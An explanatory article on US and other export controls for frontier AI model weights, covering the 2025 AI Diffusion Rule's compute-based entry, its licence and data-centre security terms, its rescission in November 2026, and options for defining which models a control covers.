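# Export controls on frontier AI model weights as dual-use or military items

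## Model weights and how export control works

Export controls on AI model weights require a government licence to send the weights of a highly capable AI model to another country or to a foreign recipient. Weights are the numerical values that a model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture (the design of its calculations), they are enough to run it. Governments have long licensed exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and they license weapons under stricter rules. The United States added the weights of some frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) to its dual-use list in January 2025 and removed them in November 2026 without ever enforcing the control. China issued its own draft control in October 2026. Other proposals would treat weights as munitions or add them to the common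 dual-use list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states.

### Weights, copies and hosted models

Developers start a model by choosing its architecture, an arrangement of mathematical operations, and writing it as computer code. At that point the model's output is close to meaningless. They then train it by feeding it large quantities of data while an optimisation algorithm scores the output and adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine how heavily the result of each operation counts. After enough rounds of adjustment, the same code gives useful answers.

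The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US dual-use export controls, gave its reason for controlling model weights in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It reasoned that architectures and supporting code are often public, and that a competitor may be able to reverse-engineer those that aren't much more easily than train a new set of weights. Training is expensive, and BIS reported that leading developers had increased the computing power used for their largest models by many orders of magnitude over the previous decade. The resulting weights are files that anyone with access can copy.

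Weights combined with architecture "are the entire, functioning model", according to a footnote to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Someone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. They can also change it by training it further on new data (fine-tuning) or by storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on cheaper machines (quantization). They still need advanced chips to run a frontier model at any scale, which is partly why the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts access to chips.

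Someone who queries a hosted model sends a prompt to a server and gets an answer back, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out. Whoever runs the server can keep records, block some requests and close accounts. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the US developer Anthropic cut off every user of two of its models at once in June 2026 in response to a government order. A developer could not cut off people who already had copies of the weights on their own machines.

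US frontier developers have traditionally kept their weights private and sold access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Vagle describes this arrangement and contrasts it with models that users run for themselves. A model is closed-weight if its developer keeps the weights private, and open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify them.

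US developers may need to store closed model weights in data centres abroad to serve foreign customers well, and the Bureau of Industry and Security accepted this as a reason not to ban such transfers outright. It also judged that some risk of theft or diversion remains even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls.

### Dual-use items and munitions

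The United States runs two main licensing systems for exports. Dual-use items fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the President regulate exports and directs that the work go mainly through the Commerce Department, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). The department keeps the Commerce Control List of items that need particular attention.

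According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover nearly everything inside the United States, US-origin items wherever they are, and some foreign-made items that contain US content or were made using US technology. Many ordinary goods are subject to the EAR but don't need a licence. Unlisted items are labelled EAR99 and can usually be exported without one. Technology and software published without restriction mostly fall outside the regulations, which matters a good deal for open-weight models.

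Munitions fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers under a separate statute, the Arms Export Control Act. Items on the ITAR's US Munitions List are called "defense articles". According to Stony Brook University's guide to the rules, a defense article may not leave the country without a licence or an exemption, and neither is available for countries under a US arms embargo. A larger product that contains a listed component also comes under the ITAR. The EAR are less strict about components. A foreign-made product generally stays outside them if controlled US content makes up 25 per cent or less of its value, or 10 per cent for the most restricted destinations, though BIS has withdrawn this allowance for several sensitive categories.

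A note in FindLaw's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services* states that, under the ITAR, the intended use of an article after export, military or civilian, is not by itself a factor in whether it is a defense article. A commercial product does not become a defense article because an army buys it, and a listed missile part stays on the list even if the buyer is a civilian. The Commerce list also includes some less sensitive military items, in its "600 series." Exporters who cannot tell which system applies may ask the State Department for a formal ruling.

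### The parts of a control

Each entry on the Commerce Control List describes an item and has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The January 2025 rule created ECCN 4E091 for closed weights. The 4 stands for the computer category, and the E means the weights are classified as technology rather than software, which would be a D.

A licence is the government's permission for a stated transaction. Whether an exporter needs one depends on both the entry and the destination. Since November 2026, for example, sellers have needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Malaysia, one of five countries that BIS singled out for their risk of diversion. They don't need one if the chips are going to a US-headquartered company and they meet reporting conditions. The 2025 control on weights was wider and required a licence for every destination. Regulators soften such requirements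 with licence exceptions, which are standing permissions for transactions that meet set conditions.

Review policy tells applicants how officials will treat a request. Under a presumption of approval, officials expect to grant the licence unless something counts against it, and under a presumption of denial, they expect to refuse it. Case-by-case review falls between the two. Two controls with identical list entries can therefore have opposite effects, and a government can tighten or loosen a control without changing the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to export some chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

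An end-use control depends on what the recipient will do with an item. The clearest recent example is the November 2026 rule on advanced chips. Under this rule, an exporter needs a licence to send the chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says the requirement also covers a later change of use, even by an owner who had no part in the original sale. BIS can apply such controls to one company at a time through an is-informed letter, a private notice that a specified transaction now needs a licence.

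These controls apply only if there is an export, which the EAR define broadly to include sending a file abroad as well as shipping physical goods. There is an exception for unclassified technology or software protected by end-to-end encryption of a set standard, provided that the sender does not intentionally store it in an arms-embargoed country. However, a person who gives someone the password or key, knowing that this will release the technology, needs the same authorisation as for sending the technology itself.

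An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If a chip designer in Texas lets an engineer on a work visa read controlled design files, this counts as an export to the engineer's home country. Permanent residents and naturalised citizens do not count as foreign persons. For an engineer who has held several nationalities, the EAR count only the most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the ITAR count every one the person has ever held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. The concept covers source code, the instructions programmers write, but not object code, the version machines execute. Weights do not closely resemble either. The Harvard Law Review essay considers access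 to the weights, which some of a developer's own employees have, to be probably a release of technology.

Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it was made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. BIS wrote a version of the rule for model weights. If a company in Norway trained a model in its own data centre on advanced chips subject to the EAR, and the weights fitted ECCN 4E091, they came under US rules even if no American had handled them. A note extended the provision to weights that were later fine-tuned or quantized. This version was still in the regulations in April 2026, but it applied only to weights covered by ECCN 4E091, and that entry has since been removed.

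### Events from January 2025 to November 2026

- 15 January 2025: BIS published the rule usually known by the short name AI Diffusion Rule, with licence requirements for advanced chips and for the closed weights of the most advanced models. Exporters had until 15 May to comply.
- 13 May 2025: The Commerce Department, now under the Trump administration, announced the rule's rescission and told its staff not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations, as GAO observed a year later.
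- 12 June 2026: The department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter that barred foreign nationals from two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless the company obtained a licence. It eased the restriction on 26 June and lifted it on 30 June.
- October 2026: China issued draft export controls on model weights.
- 19 November 2026: BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and removed ECCN 4E091.

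### Limits on supply and norms on use

National controls are less effective if a buyer can get the same item from another country, so exporting states coordinate. The Wassenaar Arrangement is their broadest forum for conventional arms and dual-use items. About forty states belong to it, including the United States, Russia and most members of the European Union, but not China. Members decide by consensus, and since 1996 they have agreed on two common lists, one of arms and one of dual-use goods and technologies. Each member writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions, and no member can veto another's sale.

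Export control lists and licences limit supply by letting a government decide who receives an item. A military norm is a shared expectation among states about how armed forces may acquire or use a technology, and it applies both to states that already have the technology and to those that want it. Chemical weapons are subject to both kinds of restraint. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of poison gas in war, regardless of who made it. The Australia Group, an informal body of exporting states formed in 1985, coordinates licensing of the chemicals and equipment that a state could use to make poison gas. For frontier AI models, the question is whether licensing the weights can shape what armed forces do with them, given that any holder can copy the file perfectly at almost no cost.

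## The January 2025 US rule on closed weights and its rescission

The United States put closed weights on its dual-use list as part of a larger rule about chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of its 41 pages deal with worldwide licensing and country quotas for the advanced chips needed to train frontier models, and a shorter part created ECCN 4E091, the entry for the resulting weights. The Trump administration announced the withdrawal of the whole rule two days before exporters had to comply, so the weights entry never took practical effect. The entry is still worth examining because it is a complete design for a weight control, and China's draft of October 2026 uses the same compute threshold.

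### BIS's reasons

BIS started from the harm a frontier model could do in the wrong hands, relying on a 2024 threat assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. According to that assessment, AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist in human rights violations such as mass surveillance. In BIS's example, a model trained on descriptions of chemical compounds or biological sequences might provide protocols and troubleshooting advice that let people without specialist training make a weapon cheaply.

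The 2025 rule's concern with military use came from the reasoning behind the US chip controls of October 2022. BIS had determined then that certain foreign armed forces and intelligence services would use advanced AI to make their decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. It also expected them to improve their autonomous systems, such as those for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. The countries of concern in the 2025 rule were Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. ECCN 4E091 had no test of military use. Whether an exporter needed a licence, and its chances of getting one, depended on the computation used to train the model and on where the recipient had its headquarters. A hospital and an air force in the same country came under the same licensing presumption, although the EAR's general end-use rules could add restrictions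 for the air force.

The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that a foreign government might copy a model's architecture and code but could not train the weights without thousands of advanced chips. Controls on chips and on weights therefore blocked two routes to the same capability. Someone who holds the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily than someone who only sends queries. Developers usually build in these safeguards to stop the model from helping with nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber weapons.

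BIS wanted strict review because a leak of an advanced model's weights could be permanent. A terrorist organisation that obtained them might keep access to everything the model can do, and officials would struggle to stop further copies. BIS thought it was too late to control models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, since companies already stored their weights around the world and foreign developers offered such models too. It expected the next generation, at 10^26 operations, to lower the barriers to dangerous activities significantly. Licensing would slow the spread of each new generation's weights and give people time to understand the risks and develop safeguards. Foreign customers could still use the models through apps and APIs, on which the rule placed no new restrictions.

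The control did not cover open-weight models. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best of them to be less powerful than the best closed models because their developers had used less computing power and closed-model developers kept their algorithmic advances to themselves. BIS also said that publishing weights let independent researchers study model safety and defences against cyberattacks, and let small companies build products that need expertise the leading developers lack. It noted that many of the best translation apps came from small firms using open weights. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks for now, and it said the government would keep monitoring open models.

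### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The entry covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". Parameters are all the values a model learns in training, including weights in the narrow sense and biases, which are constants added to the result of a calculation. The rule also calls all of these values "model weights".

Operations are the mathematical steps of training. Developers had to count the main training run (pre-training) and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not the work of collecting and selecting data. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a single layer that connects I input units to O output units and so has N = I × O weights. Passing one data point forward through the layer takes 2N operations (N multiplications and N additions), and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight, takes 4N. Training on D data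 points therefore takes 6ND operations. If the same formula held for an entire model with a trillion weights, its developer would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion data points (in a language model, words or parts of words).

BIS treated training compute as a reasonable stand-in for performance and left room to adopt a better measure. Developers often train models on text that other models have written, and counting only the new model's training operations would miss much of the computation behind it. So if more than 10 per cent of those operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it as well.

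Suppose a company had spent 5 × 10^25 operations training a model, a fifth of them on text from a closed model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. The company's own training was only half the threshold, but the total would have been at least 1.3 × 10^26, so the entry would have covered the new weights. If several closed models had supplied the text, only the one with the most training operations would have counted, and no operation would have counted twice. This way of counting covered some cases of distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another. It would have been hard to apply to a competitor's model, since a company cannot easily find out how much computation a rival has used.

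The entry did not cover published weights, whatever the size of the model. It also excluded private models built on published ones, up to a limit on the extra training. BIS put this limit at 2 × 10^25 operations in the preamble, which explains the rule, but the binding text of the entry set it at 2.5 × 10^25. The limit could also rise above that figure, to a quarter of the operations needed to match the best published model. For example, if a company privately added 3 × 10^25 operations to a published model trained with 9 × 10^25, the total would pass 10^26 and the extra training would exceed the limit, so the weights would need a licence. Adding 2 × 10^25 would also take the total past 10^26, but the exclusion would apply.

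The entry also excluded some closed models, because BIS reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to divert a closed model weaker than one that anyone could download. In the preamble, BIS described the excluded models as those "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", but the entry set the threshold in training operations. It excluded closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, using the most efficient published methods. The most advanced published model was determined by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks (standard tests of ability).

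The exclusion therefore depended on how much computation had gone into the closed model, not on its test scores. A model trained with very good private methods might beat every open rival and still fall below the threshold, while a weaker model trained wastefully might stay above it. BIS added that the threshold should not fall when training methods improve, so it could rise over time but never drop. Exporters could classify their own models using published BIS guidance or published technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated models. If neither was available, they could ask BIS for a ruling.

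### Licences and storage abroad

Exporters needed a licence to send controlled weights to any foreign country or to transfer them between parties within one. BIS's main legal ground was regional stability, and it added an anti-terrorism control for Iran, Syria and North Korea. It eased the requirement for companies based in the United States or in 18 other countries and territories: ten of the 27 EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), Norway, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS chose them because their governments had measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology and because their firms were likely to use advanced AI in economically useful ways.

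The rule describes three different policies for reviewing applications, so summaries of it differ. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security first described a presumption of denial for every application, then a presumption of denial for destinations outside the favoured group and of approval for those inside it. The regulation itself, which prevails over the preamble, has a presumption of denial for end users whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are outside the group. It has no presumption of approval for weights and does not mention the destination, so an Indian company would have faced the presumption of denial even if it wanted to keep the weights in Paris.

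Most companies in the favoured group of countries would not have needed to apply for a licence, because they could use License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), the only standing permission that covered controlled weights. It allowed exports to companies with their ultimate headquarters in the group, including US companies' own facilities abroad, as long as the weights did not go to Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

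| Recipient's ultimate headquarters | Where the weights are stored | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| United States or one of the 18 partners | Anywhere except Macau and arms-embargoed countries | No application needed if the storage site meets the security conditions |
| United States or one of the 18 partners | Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China | Licence needed; the regulation has no presumption either way |
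| Anywhere else | Any foreign country | Licence needed; presumption of denial |

The security conditions came from the guidelines for data centres seeking pre-approved status to buy large numbers of chips, but a site storing weights had to meet them even without that status. In parts of the preamble, BIS linked the conditions to riskier destinations. The text of AIA makes no such distinction, so they appear to have applied equally to data centres in Manchester and São Paulo. Sites did not have to comply with these security conditions until 15 January 2026.

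Data centres had to match the US government's FedRAMP High standard, which applies to cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. Server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either constant guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to vet staff who could enter unescorted. They had to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and look more closely at anyone who had worked for a company based in one of those places.

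Operators also had to store the weights on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data. For every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, they had to work out how much data it legitimately needed to send out, then monitor and cap the flow. If the permitted rate was high enough to extract all the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, thoroughly reviewed API. For a hypothetical one-terabyte weights file, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

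Operators of the pre-approved data centres also needed further permission from BIS to train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 in a country outside the favoured group, or to rent computing power to a company based outside the group for training one. Without it, they could still fine-tune such a model if this took no more than a quarter of the operations used in the original training, and they could run models for customers anywhere through an API.

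Giving employees with foreign citizenship access to controlled weights could count as a deemed export, so BIS exempted the permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or the favoured group. Without this exemption, a US developer might have needed a licence for many of its own researchers.

### Models trained abroad and cloud customers

The foreign direct product rule for weights brought some foreign-trained models under US law because of the chips used to train them. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that no one could train a model with more than 10^26 operations without advanced computing chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips that came directly from US technology. It treated those chips and servers as "major components" of the plant that produced the weights.

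A foreign developer whose weights came under the EAR did not always need a licence. A Norwegian developer could have used AIA to send its weights to another company in the favoured group, on the same terms as an American developer. A Brazilian developer could not have used AIA, so if it had trained a model above the threshold on US-controlled chips, it would have needed a US licence even to send the weights to its own office in Chile. Officials would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

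Cloud computing left another gap. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company barred from buying chips could still rent them. Once the weights of a large model became a controlled item, weights trained on rented chips might need a licence even if the rental did not.

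BIS built on this with a new "red flag", a published warning sign that should make an exporter stop and ask questions. It covered any provider that helped train a model above the threshold for a company ultimately headquartered outside the favoured group. Suppose the Californian subsidiary of a Chinese company rents a US computing cluster, trains a model and receives the weights. The weights are still in the US, but the parent in Beijing could easily obtain them. Under the guidance, the cloud provider should ask whether the customer intends to export the model and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A provider that did neither risked aiding and abetting a violation.

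The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes this as, in effect, a restriction on cloud services for Chinese AI developers. That was the likely result, since few providers would want to train a large model for a customer whose parent company would probably be refused a licence. But it was not a legal ban, because a provider that made its inquiries and found no plan to export could still train the model.

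### One model in four situations

Suppose the rule is fully in force and a Californian developer has trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold.

If a developer wants to serve British customers from servers near London, copying the model's weights there is an export of a controlled item. Licence exception AIA covers the export if the recipient is the developer's own branch or a company whose ultimate parent is based in the favoured group of countries. The developer then files no application, but it must make sure that the building, network and staff meet the security conditions. If the recipient is instead the London subsidiary of a company based in the United Arab Emirates, AIA does not apply, and the developer needs a licence, which officials will presumably refuse. British customers who only query the model need no licence in either case.

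If an Indian company asks for a copy of the weights to run on its own servers in Mumbai, the developer needs a licence, with a presumption of denial, because India is outside the favoured group. But if the developer opens its own data centre in Mumbai and keeps the weights there under the same security conditions, it can use licence exception AIA. The developer could therefore host the weights in India, and Indians could use the model through an API, but Indian companies could not easily obtain a copy. In China, the developer could not use the exception even for its own data centre.

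If a developer publishes the weights on a public website, the entry immediately stops covering them, and nobody in any country needs a licence to download them. BIS also stated that its conditions for data centres did not prevent the intentional publication of weights. Suppose that matching the newly published model would take 2.8 × 10^26 operations with the best published methods. Every closed model trained with fewer operations than that would then also fall outside the control, and a company could add up to 7 × 10^25 operations of private training to a published model without needing a licence. A single developer could therefore nearly triple the effective threshold for the whole industry without asking BIS.

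A closed model may be overtaken when another company publishes an open model that beats it on the usual benchmarks. The closed weights are then free of control only if matching the open model would take more than 3 × 10^26 operations. If the open model's developer used and published an efficient method that needs only 1.5 × 10^26, the closed weights still require a licence. The exclusion would not apply even though a foreign buyer would have no reason to steal the weights, which was BIS's own argument for the exclusion. Asking BIS for a ruling would not help, because its officials would use the same test.

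### Objections, non-enforcement and removal

Most of the opposition concerned chips. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as BIS announced it. Foreign governments, including US allies, also protested, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS gave similar reasons for withdrawing the rule. According to the law firm O'Melveny (2025), it cited industry concerns that the restrictions suppressed innovation, impeded access to global markets, and hampered US diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. In these accounts, none of the objections was specific to weights.

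BIS announced its decision on 13 May 2025 and told its staff not to enforce the rule. According to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS also promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement, but gave no date for either. BIS issued guidance on chips the same day. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, in which BIS emphasised its existing end-use controls. Other guidance covered chips from the Chinese company Huawei and the diversion of US chips. Neither law firm nor Nextgov mentions any new guidance on weights.

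According to the National Law Review article, the warning to cloud providers had depended on ECCN 4E091, so the withdrawal had the side effect of letting Chinese companies again rent chips they could not buy.

The rule then stayed in the regulations for eighteen months, because an instruction not to enforce a regulation does not repeal it. A developer reading the EAR in early 2026 would still have found a worldwide licence requirement for its most advanced weights, with a compliance date long past. Companies could reasonably ignore the requirement, but they had only an announcement to rely on. Morrison Foerster describes a broader uncertainty about whether the parts of the rule that had written earlier BIS guidance into law still applied. When the Commerce Department wanted to restrict access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, it sent the company a private letter instead of reviving the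 entry.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, and confirmed that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The interim final rule removed ECCN 4E091, several licence exceptions and the worldwide licence requirement for chips. As a result, the foreign direct product rule for weights and the warning to cloud providers no longer applied to anything.

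According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts of the 2025 rule, both concerning chips. One is License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which allows exports of advanced chips and related items to private companies that design, make or store such chips. It never covered weights, and it does not allow recipients to use the items to train AI models. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which makes many foreign-made chips subject to US law wherever they are going.

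Nothing replaced the list entry for closed frontier weights. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covers remote access to chips and servers and does not mention weights. (An executive order now requires the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".) The new rule's licence requirement for remote computing addresses some of the same fears about military use. To stop a particular transfer of weights, BIS has to rely on the EAR's general end-use controls or send an is-informed letter to the company concerned.

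## Deciding which models a control covers

An export control on weights needs a description that lets a developer tell whether its model is covered. BIS used training compute in ECCN 4E091, and the removal of that entry in November 2026 reopened the question of which measure to use. Officials could instead use the number of weights, the model's results on tests of dangerous abilities, or whether the developer designed it for military use. In general, the measures that are easiest to check are the least accurate indicators of how dangerous a model is.

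### Training compute

A developer can work out training compute from its hardware:

operations = chips × sustained operations per second per chip × seconds

A cluster of 20,000 chips, each sustaining 5 × 10^14 operations per second, performs 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. With 100,000 such chips, the run would take a little over 23 days. The calculation has to use the sustained rate because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If these chips had an advertised peak of 10^15, using that figure would double the total. BIS avoided this problem by counting the operations performed in training, but an outsider who knows only the cluster's size and the run's length has to guess the rate.

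Compute suits a licensing system because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and so knows early whether it will need a licence to store the trained model abroad. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, calls compute a useful proxy for ability because models trained with more of it tend to do better on benchmarks. The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks".

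### How many models exceed 10^26

Epoch AI lists models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The version that runs to about mid-2025 has 33 models, and only two have estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, based on the training time, the hardware and xAI's public statements. It puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but marks that estimate as speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may fall below 10^26. It could not estimate the compute for several other leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

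In May 2025 Epoch AI projected how many notable models would pass 10^26 in three scenarios:

| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | about 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms | about 80 | 528 |

If the median projection has held, about 30 models are now above the threshold. A control would probably cover more files than that. Epoch AI counts training runs, but an exporter would have to classify each version of a model separately. For example, Epoch AI treats the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one because the developer made R1 by training V3 further. The projection also leaves out models that are not public or not notable, and this matters more as a threshold falls behind the frontier. At 10^23 operations, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models but considered only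 156 of them notable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) makes a similar forecast up to 2028, but it uses the same dataset, so it is not much of an independent check.

The median scenario assumes that the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run in two years will use more than 20 times as much compute as today's largest. A threshold BIS meant for the next generation of models would cover several generations, and officials would have to process licences for all of them or raise the threshold.

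Officials could use a relative threshold, which would rise as developers train larger models. Epoch AI, for example, defines a frontier model in its database as one that ranked in the top five by training compute when it was released. This keeps the list short, but an export control based on it would still cover a model in 2027 that had ranked fifth in 2025, while exempting a larger new model that ranked sixth. Developers also seldom publish their training compute, so a company could not be sure where its own model ranked.

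### Errors of a compute threshold

Training compute is an imperfect measure of a model's ability because developers can get the same ability with less compute by improving their algorithms or by training small models on the outputs of large ones. In 2025 BIS tried to account for training on other models' outputs, but it had no adjustment for better algorithms. Epoch AI ran into the problem of improving algorithms when it estimated compute from benchmark scores. It had to leave older, less efficient models out of the comparison, and it did not apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because algorithms had improved since the comparison models were released.

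Developers can also shift computation from training to use. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 work through many steps before answering, so the same weights can give better answers if the operator uses more computation per answer. Epoch AI does not estimate these models' training compute from their scores, because the usual relationship between the two may not hold. What a foreign recipient can do with the weights therefore depends partly on how many chips it has, which a threshold based on training compute does not measure.

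The threshold also covers models that have little to do with the dangers BIS described. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, which generate video, probably took more than 10^25 operations to train. It searched for biology models of that size and found none publicly disclosed. BIS gave biological weapons as a main reason for the 2025 rule, but if these trends continue, a compute threshold would cover a video generator well before it covered a specialised model of biological sequences.

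A model's training compute is uncertain to everyone except its developer. Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on models whose compute it already knew, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. This uncertainty matters less to a US exporter, which has its own records, than to officials who want to check those records or apply US rules to weights from abroad.

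### Model size

The number of weights is the easiest measure to verify, because anyone with the file can count them, while the file doesn't record training compute. But BIS's formula calculates compute from both the number of weights and the amount of training data. If a developer trains a trillion-weight model on a tenth as much data, it uses a tenth of the compute and probably gets a much weaker model, even though the number of weights is the same.

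A size limit would also apply mainly to the files that are least convenient to steal. Someone who takes a model with a trillion weights needs a lot of expensive hardware to run it, while a small model may run on a single machine. If a developer transfers most of a large model's skill to a small one, the small one is easier to smuggle and falls outside the control. Size is a poor test on its own, but officials could use it as a rough check on a developer's compute figure, much as Epoch AI does when it combines published weight counts with the amount of training data.

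### Tested capability

Testers measure a capability by giving the model tasks and scoring the results. To test cyber capability, they can give it a piece of software, see whether it finds unknown flaws and writes code to exploit them, and run the code to check that it works. Biological capability is harder to test safely, so testers use substitutes, such as expert-written questions or trials in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. Much of the information needed to judge answers about nuclear weapon design is secret, so only a few government laboratories could write and mark a full test.

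Capability tests measure the danger much more directly than compute does. They can identify a small model with expert hacking skills and clear a large video generator. But they have to take place before the first copy goes abroad, so the government or an outside tester needs access to an unreleased model. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release and improve it afterwards, so a score applies only to the version tested. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a more skilled user might have got more out of the same model.

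Officials deciding whether a weights control covers a model should test it without its safeguards, because a recipient with the weights could train the safeguards away. HSF Kramer describes Anthropic's Fable 5 as essentially Mythos 5 with safeguards added for public use. The two models therefore belong in the same category, even though tests with Fable 5's safeguards in place would give different results.

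The standard also has to keep working as models improve. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a think tank critique, uses a definition in which a frontier model matches or exceeds the abilities of "today's most advanced models", and calls this a moving, relative benchmark. Under a relative standard, last year's model drops out of the control even though its abilities haven't changed. A fixed standard keeps it in, but would in time cover almost every new model. The danger posed by a model that meets the fixed standard would also change, because a model that finds a hundred flaws in today's software is less dangerous after the software makers have fixed them.

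Ball and a co-author (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, suggest that rules should cover large developers rather than particular models. In an export control, this would mean requiring a licence to export the weights of every company that spends more than a set amount on AI development. The control would cover the small but capable models that a large developer distils from its flagship, along with many harmless models. It would also fit poorly with the Commerce Control List, whose entries describe items, not the companies that make them.

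### The June 2026 executive order

The US government chose a capability test in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and code-breaking agency, makes the decision after consulting other officials.

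The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. It can also give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order does not mention export licences or biological weapons. By contrast, Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* quotes an earlier proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to let the government block releases on four grounds: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

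The White House finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold for covered models is classified and that officials will share it with developers only "as appropriate". A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on White House meetings, reported that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The review terms limit employees' access to the models and call for high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

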